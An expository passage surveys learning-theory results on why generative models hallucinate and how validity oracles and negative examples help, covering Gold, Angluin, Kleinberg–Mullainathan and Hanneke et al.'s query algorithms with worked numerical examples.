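# Correcting generative-model errors with outside feedback: what learning theory shows

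## What a generative model learns from, and what outside feedback adds

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, called its training sample, and then produces new items of the same kind, such as sentences, pictures or lines of code. An output is valid if it meets the standard that the examples meet. For a sentence, this may mean that it is true, and for a piece of code, that it runs. Some invalid outputs look just like valid ones. A plausible falsehood produced by a language model is usually called a hallucination.

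Generative models make errors partly because of the sample they learn from. A corpus of true statements contains no false statements marked as false, so a program that learns from the corpus alone gets plenty of information about which statements are true but very little about which are false. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can infer from data, studies how much of this problem would remain with unlimited computing power and a flawless corpus. It also studies what changes when information about validity comes from outside the sample, such as from a fact-checker or a compiler.

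### Truth as membership in a set

The formal models represent truth very simply, as an unknown set K of valid outputs within a countable set of possible ones. The literature calls these outputs strings, whether they are sentences or numbers. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, describe K as the facts of the world and treat everything outside it as a hallucination. The learner does not know K, but it has a possibly infinite list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, called languages, and K is one of them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, suggest reading each language as a possible world, which determines the statements that are accurate in it.

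This is coarser than ordinary usage. In a footnote, Kalavasis and colleagues set aside arithmetic slips and errors that a model copies from its training data, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. They reserve the word hallucination for plausible false text of unclear origin, such as a wrong birth date for Barack Obama. A wrong sum and a wrong birth date both lie outside K, so membership in K does not distinguish them. Copied errors cannot arise in the formal setting because the training sample contains no errors. Karbasi and colleagues concede that many real statements are also neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. They argue that ignoring such cases makes the learner's task easier, so a task that is impossible in the formal setting should be at least as hard in practice. That seems right, but it supports only the negative results. A proof that a task is possible in the formal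 setting gives much less assurance about practice than a proof that it is impossible.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Suppose the strings are the natural numbers, and the candidates for the set of valid strings are N, which contains every natural number, and N∖{1}, N∖{2}, N∖{3} and so on, where N∖{i} contains every natural number except i. Then either every number is valid or exactly one is not. This is like an endless encyclopedia with numbered entries, of which at most one is false.

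### Positive examples and labelled examples

The question of what can be learned from examples alone goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold was thinking partly of how children learn to speak, according to a survey of later work, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007). He described an endless process in which the learner receives one example at each step and names a candidate as its current guess at K.

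Gold considered two kinds of data. A text contains only positive examples. It lists the strings of K in any order, possibly with repetitions, and eventually includes every one. An informant also provides negative examples, because it lists all possible strings and labels each one as inside or outside K.

The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, its guess is correct and stays the same. A weakness of this definition is that it does not require the learner to ever detect that it has reached that step.

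No finite set of positive examples can settle whether an absent number is invalid or has not appeared yet. Suppose that K is N∖{7} and that a text has so far shown every number up to a million except 7. A text may come in any order, so these examples don't rule out 7 appearing later. Any finite set of positive examples is consistent with N, and also with N∖{i} for every i not in the set. The label "7 is invalid" settles the question because it removes every candidate except N∖{7}. The positive example "12 is valid" removes only N∖{12} and leaves infinitely many candidates.

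The same contrast holds well beyond this example. The simplest learning rule is to choose the first candidate on the list that fits the evidence so far. With an informant, this rule identifies K on any countable list, because only finitely many candidates come before K and each wrong one differs from K on some string that the informant eventually labels. With a text, the rule can fail because, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a candidate ahead of K may be a proper superset of K, which fits every positive example. In the missing-number list, N comes first, so the rule never leaves it. Moving N further down does not help, because infinitely many of the sets N∖{i} will still come after it.

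A better rule for this list is to guess that the smallest number not yet shown is missing. If a number is missing, the guess settles on it once all smaller numbers have appeared. But if K is N, the guess keeps changing forever.

No rule covers both cases. An argument that Kleinberg and Mullainathan give for arithmetic progressions adapts easily to show this. An adversary chooses the order of the text. It withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on until the learner guesses N∖{1}. The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when K is N∖{1}. The adversary then shows 1, withholds the next number that has not appeared, and continues with larger ones until the learner guesses that this number is missing. If the adversary repeats this forever, it shows every number, so K is N, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

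### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify from positive examples. The danger is always that of guessing too large a set, because no positive example will ever correct it. Her condition asks for finite evidence against that danger:

$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is a finite } T_i \subseteq L_i \text{ such that no } j \text{ satisfies } T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i .$$

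In words, each candidate Lᵢ contains a finite set of strings, its tell-tale, such that no candidate containing the tell-tale is a proper subset of Lᵢ. Suppose the learner has seen the whole tell-tale and guesses Lᵢ. K contains those strings, so it cannot be a proper subset of Lᵢ. Either the guess is right, or K has a string outside Lᵢ that will eventually appear in the text. Angluin proved that a learner can identify every member of a collection from positive examples if and only if the collection meets this condition.

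In the missing-number collection, no other candidate lies strictly inside any of the sets N∖{i}, so any finite subset of N∖{i} will serve as its tell-tale, even the empty one. N has no tell-tale, because for any finite set T of numbers there is a number i outside T, and N∖{i} then contains T and lies strictly inside N. The lack of a tell-tale for N is enough to make the whole collection unidentifiable from positive examples. If N is removed, the learner succeeds by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one not yet shown.

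Few collections of languages pass the test. Gold had already shown that no learner can learn all the regular languages from positive examples alone. These are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, and they are among the simplest languages that computer scientists study.

### Generation without identification

A model that writes text only has to produce some true statements, not describe the set of all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore kept Gold's set-up but changed the goal. At each step the learner outputs a string. It generates from K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the text. They assume that every candidate is infinite, because a finite one would run out of new strings. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate on the list, but it cannot ask whether a string belongs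 to K and is never told whether its outputs were valid.

They prove that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable collection, whichever candidate is K and whatever order the text presents it in. This result differs strikingly from those of Gold and Angluin.

The algorithm works by preferring small candidates. If one candidate that fits the examples lies inside another, the smaller is the safer source, because its strings belong to both. At step t the algorithm takes the first t candidates, keeps those that contain every example so far, and looks among them for what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical ones. A candidate is critical if it is a subset of every surviving candidate ahead of it on the list. The critical candidates form a nested chain, each inside the one before. K joins this chain after finitely many steps and stays there, since only finitely many candidates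 stand ahead of it and the text eventually eliminates each of those that does not contain K. From then on the last critical candidate is K itself or a subset of K, and the algorithm outputs the first string of that candidate that has not appeared. It never learns which link of the chain is K. (A program may have no way to decide whether one infinite set lies inside another, so the full version of the algorithm compares longer and longer finite stretches of the candidates.)

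Suppose the list runs N, N∖{1}, N∖{2} and so on, K is N∖{3}, and the text begins 10, 11, 12, 1, 2. The rule then gives these outputs.

| Step | New example | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | N | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 11 | N∖{1} | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 12 | N∖{1} | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | N∖{2} | 3 | no |
| 5 | 2 | N∖{3} | 4 | yes |

On this list, the rule soon amounts to skipping the smallest number not yet shown and outputting the next one. At step 4, this produces a hallucination. From step 5 on, the smallest number not yet shown is always 3, so the algorithm never outputs it again. But it has not learned that 3 is invalid, because if K were N, the same five examples would have led to the same five outputs, and 3 would have been valid.

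### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem guarantees that the learner's errors eventually stop, but it doesn't give a time by which they will, and no algorithm could give one for the missing-number list. After any finite sample, any new number x that a learner might output could be the one invalid number, because the set N∖{x} fits the sample. Positive examples therefore cannot guarantee that even the next output is valid, however long the training has gone on.

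Generation is easier when the list of candidates is finite. If the candidates are only N and N∖{1} up to N∖{100}, every number above 100 belongs to all of them, and a learner can safely produce those numbers before it has seen any examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a general version. If m is the largest finite number of strings that any group of candidates has in common, then after m + 1 distinct examples, the candidates that still fit share more than m strings. They must therefore share infinitely many, and the learner can safely produce any of them. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If one consists of all strings and the other of the strings of even length, an adversary can show even-length strings, which fit both, for as long as it likes.

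This result depends on the learner being free to choose what it generates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study prompts, where the output must begin with a string that somebody else picks. Their algorithm still succeeds in the limit, provided that every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. But no fixed sample size is enough, even with only two candidates. Suppose both contain every string that begins with the letter a, but of the strings that begin with b, one contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. An adversary can show any number of strings beginning with a and then prompt with b, and the learner can't tell which lengths are valid. Chatbot users choose the questions, so the prompted model is closer to practice, and in that model a learner cannot always rely on the strings that all the candidates share.

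Some of the difficulty remains even without an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues draw the examples independently from a probability distribution that covers all of K and nothing else, and study how fast the probability of error falls as the sample grows. The constants in their rates may depend on the distribution, which the learner does not know, so even when the rate is fast, the learner cannot tell when its error has become small. The missing-number problem also remains. If K is N and the number 7 turns up with probability one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand draws will lack it about 37 per cent of the time, and the learner then cannot tell from the sample whether 7 belongs to K. Kalai and Vempala have also proved a lower bound on how often calibrated models, whose probabilities match observed frequencies, must hallucinate.

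The other loss is breadth, the ability to produce all of the unseen strings of K and not just some of them. Validity alone is easy to achieve. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a language model whose only output is "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. Engineers call milder forms of this failure "mode collapse".

On the missing-number list, the algorithm loses little breadth. If K is N, it withholds one valid number at a time, until that number appears in the text. The loss can grow if the list is enlarged so that any finite set of numbers may be missing. With the candidates in a suitable order, the critical candidates are N, then N without one number, then N without two, and so on. An adversary who presents the small numbers late can make the algorithm withhold more and more of them, though all are valid if K is N. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe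 the same drift in general. Their algorithm generates too broadly at first and makes errors, and later it may draw on ever thinner parts of K. They left open whether every method must lose breadth in this way. Kalavasis and colleagues have since shown that, for most collections, a large class of language models cannot achieve both validity and breadth from positive examples alone.

### The kinds of outside feedback

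In all these cases, the positive sample gives the learner no way to tell an invalid string from a valid one that has not come up yet. Outside feedback can help in several forms, which differ in who chooses the string and when the answer comes. With a validity query, the learner asks an outside oracle whether a possible output is valid, so it can check 7 before using it. Labelled negatives are invalid strings that someone else has chosen and labelled, and the learner needs only one for the missing-number list. With a mistake report, the learner finds out whether an output was invalid only after producing it, so it finds the missing number by producing it once. A grade scores an answer and also sets the score for "I don't know", so it affects whether guessing at 7 is worth the risk. A fallible verifier is a person, program or model that judges outputs and is sometimes wrong, so the learner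 still has to weigh the message "7 is invalid" as evidence.

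## An oracle that says which outputs are invalid

On the missing-number list, a learner makes errors because its examples do not settle which numbers are valid. A generative model can also make errors because it is too simple to match its examples closely. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, call this second kind "model error". Their learner sees valid examples and can also ask an oracle whether an output is valid. They show that the number of queries it needs depends heavily on what kind of model it may return.

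### Model error

Training chooses a model from a family, such as all bell curves or all neural networks of a certain size. Each model is a probability distribution over outputs, and training usually picks the one that makes the examples most probable. If no model in the family matches the true distribution, the best fit may give much of its probability to invalid outputs.

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) give an example in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*. They take samples from the standard normal distribution, delete those that lie 1.5 or more away from zero, and fit a new normal distribution to the rest. The new distribution is narrower, but because every normal distribution has tails, it still produces outputs in the deleted region, where it had no training examples. Even with unlimited data, about 4 per cent of its outputs would fall there (its standard deviation would be about 0.74).

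The main example from Hanneke and colleagues uses rectangles. Suppose the valid outputs are the points in an irregular region of the plane, the examples cover this region evenly, and each model in the family is the uniform distribution over a rectangle. Maximum likelihood then selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples, and most of that rectangle may lie outside the valid region. A smaller rectangle inside the region would fit the data worse but produce no invalid outputs.

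The same thing happens with text. A trigram model chooses each word based only on the two words before it, and for decades such models were the standard language models. One fitted to the Wall Street Journal produced the phrase "rates of interest stores as Mexico and gram Brazil on market conditions". Short stretches sound like the newspaper, but the phrase as a whole is meaningless.

For some kinds of text, a program can detect invalid output. The compiler for LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, rejects a formula that opens two braces and closes only one. If a model chooses each character based only on the last n characters, its choice can't depend on whether a brace from further back is still open, so the best-fitting model of this type will sometimes leave one open. Other models of this type never do. One of them always closes a brace within n characters and never opens a brace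 inside another. It cannot write nested formulas, so it fits real LaTeX less well, but everything it writes compiles. A learner could use the compiler as its oracle to find such a model.

Whoever builds the oracle has to decide what counts as invalid. Hanneke and colleagues discuss a neural network that Andrej Karpathy trained on Wikipedia's source text. It generated links to the nonexistent pages "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". An oracle that accepts links to missing pages lets the model keep inventing plausible titles, while one that rejects them may limit the model to links it has seen.

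### Coverage against validity

Hanneke and colleagues judge a model by its coverage and its validity. Coverage depends on how much probability the model gives to future examples from the true distribution, and validity is the probability that its outputs are valid. These aims can conflict. A program that repeats random training examples has perfect validity but has learned nothing about examples it has not seen.

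Suppose the valid region is an L-shape in a 10-by-10 grid, made up of the bottom four rows and the four leftmost columns. It has 64 cells, and the true distribution is uniform over them. The largest rectangle inside the L is the strip of the bottom four rows. Raising the strip's top edge adds cells from both the upright part of the L and the empty corner.

| Rows in the rectangle | Share of true examples covered | Share of outputs that are invalid |
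|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 12% |
| 6 | 75% | 20% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 36% |

Maximum likelihood picks the bottom row of this table, since only the full square contains all the examples. Someone who cannot accept invalid outputs has to pick the top row, which leaves out more than a third of the examples. This conflict arises partly because the family contains only uniform distributions over rectangles. A model that chose at random between the horizontal strip and the vertical one would cover all of the L and nothing else, but it is not in the family.

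A penalty for invalid outputs may also change what a model writes about. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a corpus that mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model can imitate the style of the papers without being able to write a valid proof. If the penalty for invalid proofs is high, the model may do better by writing mostly poems like those of the four-year-olds.

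### The formal goal

Let p be the true distribution, Q the family of models, and q one of its members, which gives the output x the probability q_x. Two numbers describe how good q is:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(q)=\mathbf{E}_{x\sim p}\,[L(q_x)],\qquad \mathrm{Inv}(q)=\Pr_{x\sim q}[\,x \text{ is invalid}\,].$$

The loss L decreases as the model gives an example more probability, and its values lie between 0 and a maximum M. One choice is the capped log-loss, min(M, log 1/q_x). Without the cap, a model that gave zero probability to a single odd example would have infinite loss. The cap lets a model give an outlier zero probability and still have finite loss, and it lets the learner estimate the loss reliably from a moderate sample. A simpler choice is a loss of 1 for an example that the model can never produce and 0 for any other. By this measure, the four-row strip in the table has a loss of 0.375.

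The loss is an average over true examples, while the invalidity Inv(q) is an average over the model's own outputs. Valid examples therefore let the learner estimate the loss of any model, but they may contain no information about the model's invalidity.

Let q* be the model with the lowest loss among the members of Q whose invalidity is exactly zero. The learner has to return a model q̂ such that

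$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat q)\le \mathrm{Loss}(q^*)+\varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Inv}(\hat q)\le \varepsilon_2 .$$

Hanneke and colleagues assume that all the training data are valid, so Inv(p) = 0. If some examples are invalid, the learner can query each example and discard the invalid ones, which takes one query per example. An output may be valid even if the true distribution never produces it.

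The set of valid outputs can be any set the oracle can answer questions about. The learner does not need a list of candidates for it, unlike in the model of Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The learner also does not need p to belong to Q, but Q must contain at least one fully valid model. If only the values between −1.5 and 1.5 are valid, for example, no bell curve is fully valid, so a family of bell curves would not work. The guarantee is relative to the best fully valid model in Q, so if that model covers little of the true distribution, the learner's model may cover just as little.

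Checking a proposed model is easy compared with finding one. The learner estimates the model's loss from on the order of 1/ε₁² fresh examples, and its invalidity by querying the oracle on the order of 1/ε₂ times about the model's outputs. An algorithm that succeeds three times out of four is therefore good enough, because the learner can run it several times and keep a model that passes the check.

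### The cost of staying inside the family

A proper learner must return a member of Q. This is feasible for rectangles. The learner draws many examples and considers every rectangle that has an example on each of its four sides. It then queries random points from each of these rectangles, discards those found to contain invalid points, and returns the best fit among the rest. In his lecture slides, *Learning from Positive Examples*, Christos Tzamos, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, puts the number of queries at about 1/ε⁵ for a rectangle and 1/ε^(2d+1) for a box in d dimensions, where ε is the tolerance for both loss and invalidity. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, this is 100,000 queries in the plane and 10²¹ in ten dimensions.

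Hanneke and colleagues prove that no proper learner can avoid exponential growth of this kind. They explain why with a simpler example in which the outputs are whole numbers. For each number i above zero, the family contains a model that outputs 0 half of the time and i the other half. The true distribution always outputs 0, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one secret number i*. A proper learner has to return the model for i*, because every other model in the family produces an invalid output half of the time. The examples are all 0 and contain no information about i*, so the learner can only query one number after another. If there are a million numbers, this takes about half a million queries on average, and if there are infinitely many, no fixed number of queries is enough.

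The formal lower bound, Theorem 2 of the paper, uses models that output strings of d bits. Each model is uniform over a box, which is the set of all strings with given bits at certain positions. The true distribution produces only the d strings that contain exactly one 1. A string is valid if it contains fewer than d/6 ones, or if all of its ones are in a hidden set of d/3 positions.

The best fully valid box fixes every bit outside the hidden set at 0 and frees the bits inside it. It contains a third of the true examples, so its loss is 2/3 when each uncovered example has loss 1. Theorem 2 requires the learner to come within 1/(2d) of this loss. Missing one more example would add 1/d to the loss, so the learner has to free at least d/3 positions. If one of these positions lies outside the hidden set, its bit is 1 in half of the outputs, and more than half of those outputs contain at least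 d/6 ones in total, which makes them invalid. More than a quarter of all outputs are then invalid, but Theorem 2 allows at most a quarter. The learner therefore has to find the hidden set exactly.

The true examples do not help the learner, because they are the same whatever the hidden set is. A query about a string with fewer than d/6 ones always gets the answer "valid", and a query about a string with more than d/3 ones always gets the answer "invalid". Hanneke and colleagues make the queries in between nearly useless as well by constructing a large collection of possible hidden sets, any two of which share fewer than d/6 positions. If a string has at least d/6 ones, at most one set in the collection can contain all their positions, so an "invalid" answer rules out at most one candidate. The learner must therefore search the collection almost set by set. With fewer than half as many queries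 as there are sets, it has less than an even chance of finding the right one.

The collection contains e^(d/216) sets, which grows exponentially in d but very slowly at first. The formula gives fewer than two sets at d = 100, about 100 at d = 1,000, and about a million at d = 3,000. The required accuracy also tightens as d grows, and at d = 3,000 the learner must come within 1/6,000 of the best loss. A tolerance of ε₁ = 0.1 corresponds to d = 5, where the explicit bound is worthless. The constant 216 comes from a random construction and rough probability estimates that the proof does not optimize, so the weak bound does not show that proper learning is easy in low dimensions. Theorem 2 shows how the difficulty grows with d, but it is a poor guide to how hard any particular problem of moderate size is.

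Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, restate the bound in terms of accuracy, with the number of queries exponential in 1/ε₁. They attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the model family and the data. Every model in the construction puts much of its probability on outputs that the true distribution never produces, and valid examples contain no information about those outputs.

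A learner whose answer may lie outside the family can solve both problems easily. In the haystack problem, it can always output 0, which is valid and gives the lowest possible loss. In the box problem, it can output the d strings with a single 1. If d is greater than 6, these are all valid and cover every true example, whereas the best valid box covers only a third. So the exponential number of queries is needed because the answer must belong to the family, even though the family describes the data poorly.

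### Sample, query and refit

The paper's main positive result is Algorithm 1, an improper learning algorithm that needs only a moderate number of queries for any family. It keeps a list of outputs that the oracle has marked invalid and uses them as negative examples.

1. Draw P examples from the true distribution, and start with an empty list of negatives.
2. Among the models in Q that cannot produce anything on the list, find the one with the lowest loss on the examples.
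3. Draw T outputs from this model and query each of them.
4. If none is invalid, return the model and stop. Otherwise add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 2.
5. If R rounds have passed without success, choose one of the R fitted models at random. The final model samples from it but keeps an output only if some model from a later round can also produce it. In place of any other output, it gives an example that is known to be valid.

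Steps 2 to 4 alone would eventually find a good model, but they might take far too long. In the haystack, the algorithm fits the model for some number i in each round, finds that i is invalid and tries another, so it could go through almost the whole domain. Step 5 ends the search. Suppose that after R rounds the algorithm picks the model that outputs 0 or 58. The number 58 is on the list of negatives, so no later model can produce it, but all of them can produce 0. The final model therefore replaces 58 with a valid training example, which is also 0, so it always outputs 0 and the algorithm doesn't need to find i*.

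The following example is adapted from Tzamos's slides, with slightly different samples. The training examples are 3, 5, 13 and 89, and the valid numbers, unknown to the learner, are the prime Fibonacci numbers. The first model produces odd numbers, and the oracle accepts 13 but rejects 15 and 33. The second produces primes, which fits the examples and avoids both rejected numbers, but the oracle rejects 7. The third produces Fibonacci numbers, and the oracle rejects 8. Each of these models produces some invalid numbers, but a final model that draws primes and keeps only those that are also Fibonacci numbers produces only valid ones. With so few samples this is partly luck, and the proof depends on drawing enough outputs in each round.

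### Why invalid outputs become rare

To prove that the final model seldom produces invalid outputs, let A be a model from one of the rounds and B any other model in Q. Suppose that, with probability at least ε₂/R, A produces an invalid output that B can also produce. The algorithm draws enough outputs from A that it will almost certainly get one of these. That output goes on the list of negatives, and since B can produce it, the algorithm will never choose B in a later round.

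Hanneke and colleagues set T high enough that this holds for all the pairs at once with probability at least 7/8. When it does, for any model the algorithm chooses after A, the probability that A produces an invalid output that the later model could also produce is below ε₂/R.

The final model keeps an output of A only if a later model can produce it too. There are fewer than R later models, and each lets through invalid outputs with a total probability below ε₂/R, so together they let through less than ε₂. This argument holds even if most of A's outputs are invalid, provided that the later models produce different invalid outputs.

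The same argument covers the case where the algorithm stops early, with A and B as the same model. If A's invalidity were ε₂/R or more, the T samples would almost certainly have included an invalid output, and the algorithm would not have returned A.

### Why the loss stays low

The loss can go up if model A fits poorly, or if the filter in step 5 removes valid outputs that occur in the true distribution. A poor fit is easy to rule out. The fully valid model q* never produces an invalid output, so the list of negatives cannot exclude it and step 2 can always choose it. Any other model that step 2 chooses must have at least as low a loss on the examples. With P examples, the measured loss of every model in Q is close to its true loss, so the true loss of A is at most ε₁/2 above that of q*.

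The filter does harm when it removes an output that A can produce but no later model can. It removes an output x only if the algorithm picks the last round whose model can produce x, because for any earlier choice, that last model can still produce x. So at most one of the R possible choices makes the filter remove x. On average over the random choice in step 5, the filter removes outputs that make up at most 1/R of the true distribution.

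The average does not rule out an unlucky pick. If the algorithm chooses the last round, for example, there are no later models and the filter removes everything. But by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the share the filter removes is at most 16/R with probability at least 15/16. Each removed example adds at most M to the loss. Hanneke and colleagues set R to 32M/ε₁, which makes the extra loss at most ε₁/2 and the total at most ε₁.

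The final model can still be repetitive. If the filter rejects most of A's outputs, the final model produces the substitute example most of the time. This doesn't raise the loss, because every output that passes the filter keeps the probability that A gave it. The definition of success therefore allows a very repetitive model, as long as enough of its remaining probability is on the true examples.

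### The number of queries

Theorem 3 of the paper gives the cost of Algorithm 1. With probability at least 3/4 it meets both requirements, and up to constant factors it uses

$$\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2}\log|Q|\ \text{ examples}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}\log|Q|\ \text{ queries,}$$

where |Q| is the number of models in the family. Suppose that M = 1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, and that the family has 2²⁰ models, or about a million. The natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is about 13.9. If the constants are ignored, the learner needs about 1,400 examples and 140,000 queries. A compiler could answer that many in a short time. A person who took a minute over each would need more than 2,300 hours.

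The constants are large, however. For these values, the proof sets R to 320 and its requirement on T comes to about 695,000 queries per round, or about 220 million queries if all the rounds take place. A more careful analysis might lower this total, but the simple formula is a much better guide to how the number of queries scales than to how large it is.

The number of queries grows in proportion to log |Q|, so increasing the number of models in the family from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰ only doubles it. The number is more sensitive to ε₂, and reducing the permitted invalidity from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies it by ten. Hanneke and colleagues also extend the theorem to infinite families, replacing log |Q| with two standard measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the fat-shattering dimension.

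Rare errors take many queries to find because the learner finds them by sampling. An invalid output that appears once in a thousand draws takes about a thousand draws to appear, and the learner has to query each draw to recognise it. Testing a finished model has the same problem. If 300 outputs in a row are valid, one can be 95 per cent confident that the invalidity is below 1 per cent, but lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 valid outputs in a row. Algorithm 1 needs more queries than this because it has to detect shared nonsense whose probability is only ε₂/R.

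Queries may not be enough if the learner must never produce an invalid output. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, study a learner that has valid examples and validity queries and must return a set containing nearly all of the true distribution and no invalid outputs. They prove that no number of examples and queries fixed in advance is enough for it to succeed on a class with the same structure as the missing-number list. The learner can safely include only the numbers it has seen or checked, and these make up a small part of the true distribution if it is spread over enough numbers. A learner that may be wrong 1 per cent of the time can avoid this problem by outputting the numbers from 1 to 1,000 equally often, since at most one of them is invalid.

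Theorem 3 makes no assumption about which outputs are valid, and Rittler and Chaudhuri have since shown that fewer queries are enough under additional assumptions.

### Allowing a fixed share of invalid outputs

Comparing the learner with a fully valid model is unhelpful when the family contains no such model, as with the bell curves, or only ones with very poor coverage. Hanneke and colleagues therefore also study partial validity. The user sets a level α, and q* is now the model with the lowest loss among those whose invalidity is at most α. The learner must come within ε₁ of that loss while keeping its own invalidity below α + ε₂. In the L-shaped example, setting α = 0.2 would make q* the six-row rectangle, raising its coverage from 62.5 to 75 per cent.

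This change makes Algorithm 1 unusable. When the standard is full validity, the learner only has to remember a list of negatives, because one invalid output disqualifies a model. If the standard allows 20 per cent invalidity, one invalid output is no longer enough to rule a model out, so the learner has to estimate how often each model produces invalid outputs.

Their Algorithm 2 does this for many models at once. It keeps a pool of the models whose loss on the examples is below some level, and produces each output by sampling from a model picked at random from the pool. If the chosen model gives the output vastly more probability than the pool does on average, the algorithm replaces it with a known valid one. Such replacements are too rare to raise the loss by much. This rule lets the learner reuse a single batch of queried outputs to estimate the invalidity of every model in the pool, by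 giving more weight to the outputs that model is more likely to produce.

If the pool as a whole is valid enough, the algorithm returns it as the final model. If not, at least a fraction ε₂/5 of the models in the pool must have an invalidity that is too high, and the algorithm removes them and tries again. It removes q* only if one of its estimates is badly off. If the pool becomes empty, the algorithm starts again with a higher permitted loss.

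Theorem 4 states that this works when the loss function is convex, with a number of queries that is at most, up to constants,

$$k^3\,(\log|Q|)^2\,\log(k\log|Q|),\qquad\text{where } k=\frac{M}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}.$$

With the same numbers as before, this upper bound comes to about 1.8 trillion, compared with 140,000 for full validity. Nobody has shown that partial validity needs that many. The bound is still polynomial in all the quantities, so it avoids the exponential growth that affects proper learning.

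The algorithm also works if the oracle gives grades between valid and invalid, as long as the learner knows at least one output that is certainly valid. Hanneke and colleagues suggest using a dummy symbol as this output, which the model would produce as a simple form of abstention when it would otherwise risk producing something invalid.

### The fitting step and the open question

Theorems 3 and 4 cover the number of examples and queries, not computing time. Step 2 of Algorithm 1 finds the best-fitting model that cannot produce any of the listed negatives. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the learner has a procedure for this, which they call an optimisation oracle (unrelated to the oracle that judges validity). Algorithm 1 is fast as a whole if this procedure is fast and the learner can quickly sample from the fitted models and check whether a given model can produce a given output.

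The assumption is strong for neural networks. Training finds a network that fits well, but generally doesn't guarantee the best fit. Most language models also compute the probability of each next word with the softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. Such a model can in principle produce every string, so it cannot exclude any list of negatives, and it is not fully valid unless the sampling procedure cuts off improbable words. Partial validity is a more natural goal for these models.

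But partial validity still lacks an efficient algorithm. Algorithm 2 has to go through the models in its pool one by one, which is feasible for a million models but not for all the settings of a neural network's weights. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a computationally efficient algorithm exists for partial validity when the learner has an optimisation oracle, and no later paper appears to have settled this. In 2024, Rittler and Chaudhuri knew of no theoretical work on this formulation besides the 2018 paper.

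The nearest later result, in *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026), concerns a different problem, in which the learner has no validity oracle. The learner is given random valid examples and a class that contains the true set of valid outputs, and must learn to sample evenly from that set. The algorithm resembles the loop of Algorithm 1. It fits a set to the examples, samples from the fitted set, treats these samples as negatives, refits, and keeps only what the new set has in common with all the earlier ones. It can treat the samples as negatives without an oracle because it does so only while the fitted set is still far larger than the true one, when almost everything in it is invalid.

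Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that there is a class for which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample without a validity oracle. This holds even though there are fast procedures for fitting labelled examples and for sampling from any single set in the class. The result does not carry over directly to a learner that can ask which outputs are invalid, because the answers might supply what the learner otherwise lacks.

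Kong and Chaudhuri apply a simplified version of this loop, without the guarantees, to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. In each round they draw T images, query whether each is valid, and continue training with the invalid ones added to the examples the second network learns to classify as fake. This makes invalid images less likely but does not rule them out. In their experiments on image datasets, the method removed unwanted kinds of image while keeping quality high, using a fraction of the computation needed for full retraining.

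Kong and Chaudhuri had to choose whether to split a fixed number of queries into a few large rounds or many small ones. If each round leaves fewer invalid outputs to find, a single large round collects the most negative examples. But some invalid outputs may be harder to remove than others, and later rounds concentrate on those. Kong and Chaudhuri could analyse this choice only in a much simplified mathematical model of training.

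Kong and Chaudhuri also object to filters that run after generation, because a filter takes up memory and time, and anyone who receives the model can leave it out. The objection applies to step 5 of Algorithm 1, because the final model must run all the later models each time it produces an output. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (2023) describes two options for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. After each round of sampling and labelling, a classifier trained on the labels steers the model away from invalid outputs. The engineer can either keep all the classifiers, whose number grows with every round, or train a single new model to imitate the steered one.

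## When assumptions can replace some of the queries

In the example above, the 2018 algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues needs about 140,000 queries, partly because it assumes nothing about which outputs are valid or whether the true distribution belongs to the model family. A learner that assumes something about either may need far fewer queries, and sometimes none, but its guarantee then depends on the assumption being true.

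### Truthful examples are not enough

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study a learner that has valid examples but no oracle. They call the source of the examples the demonstrator, and a model's invalidity its hallucination rate. If the model is within total variation distance ε of the demonstrator, it hallucinates at a rate of at most ε, because the demonstrator never does. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's distribution, so it cannot verify that its model is this close.

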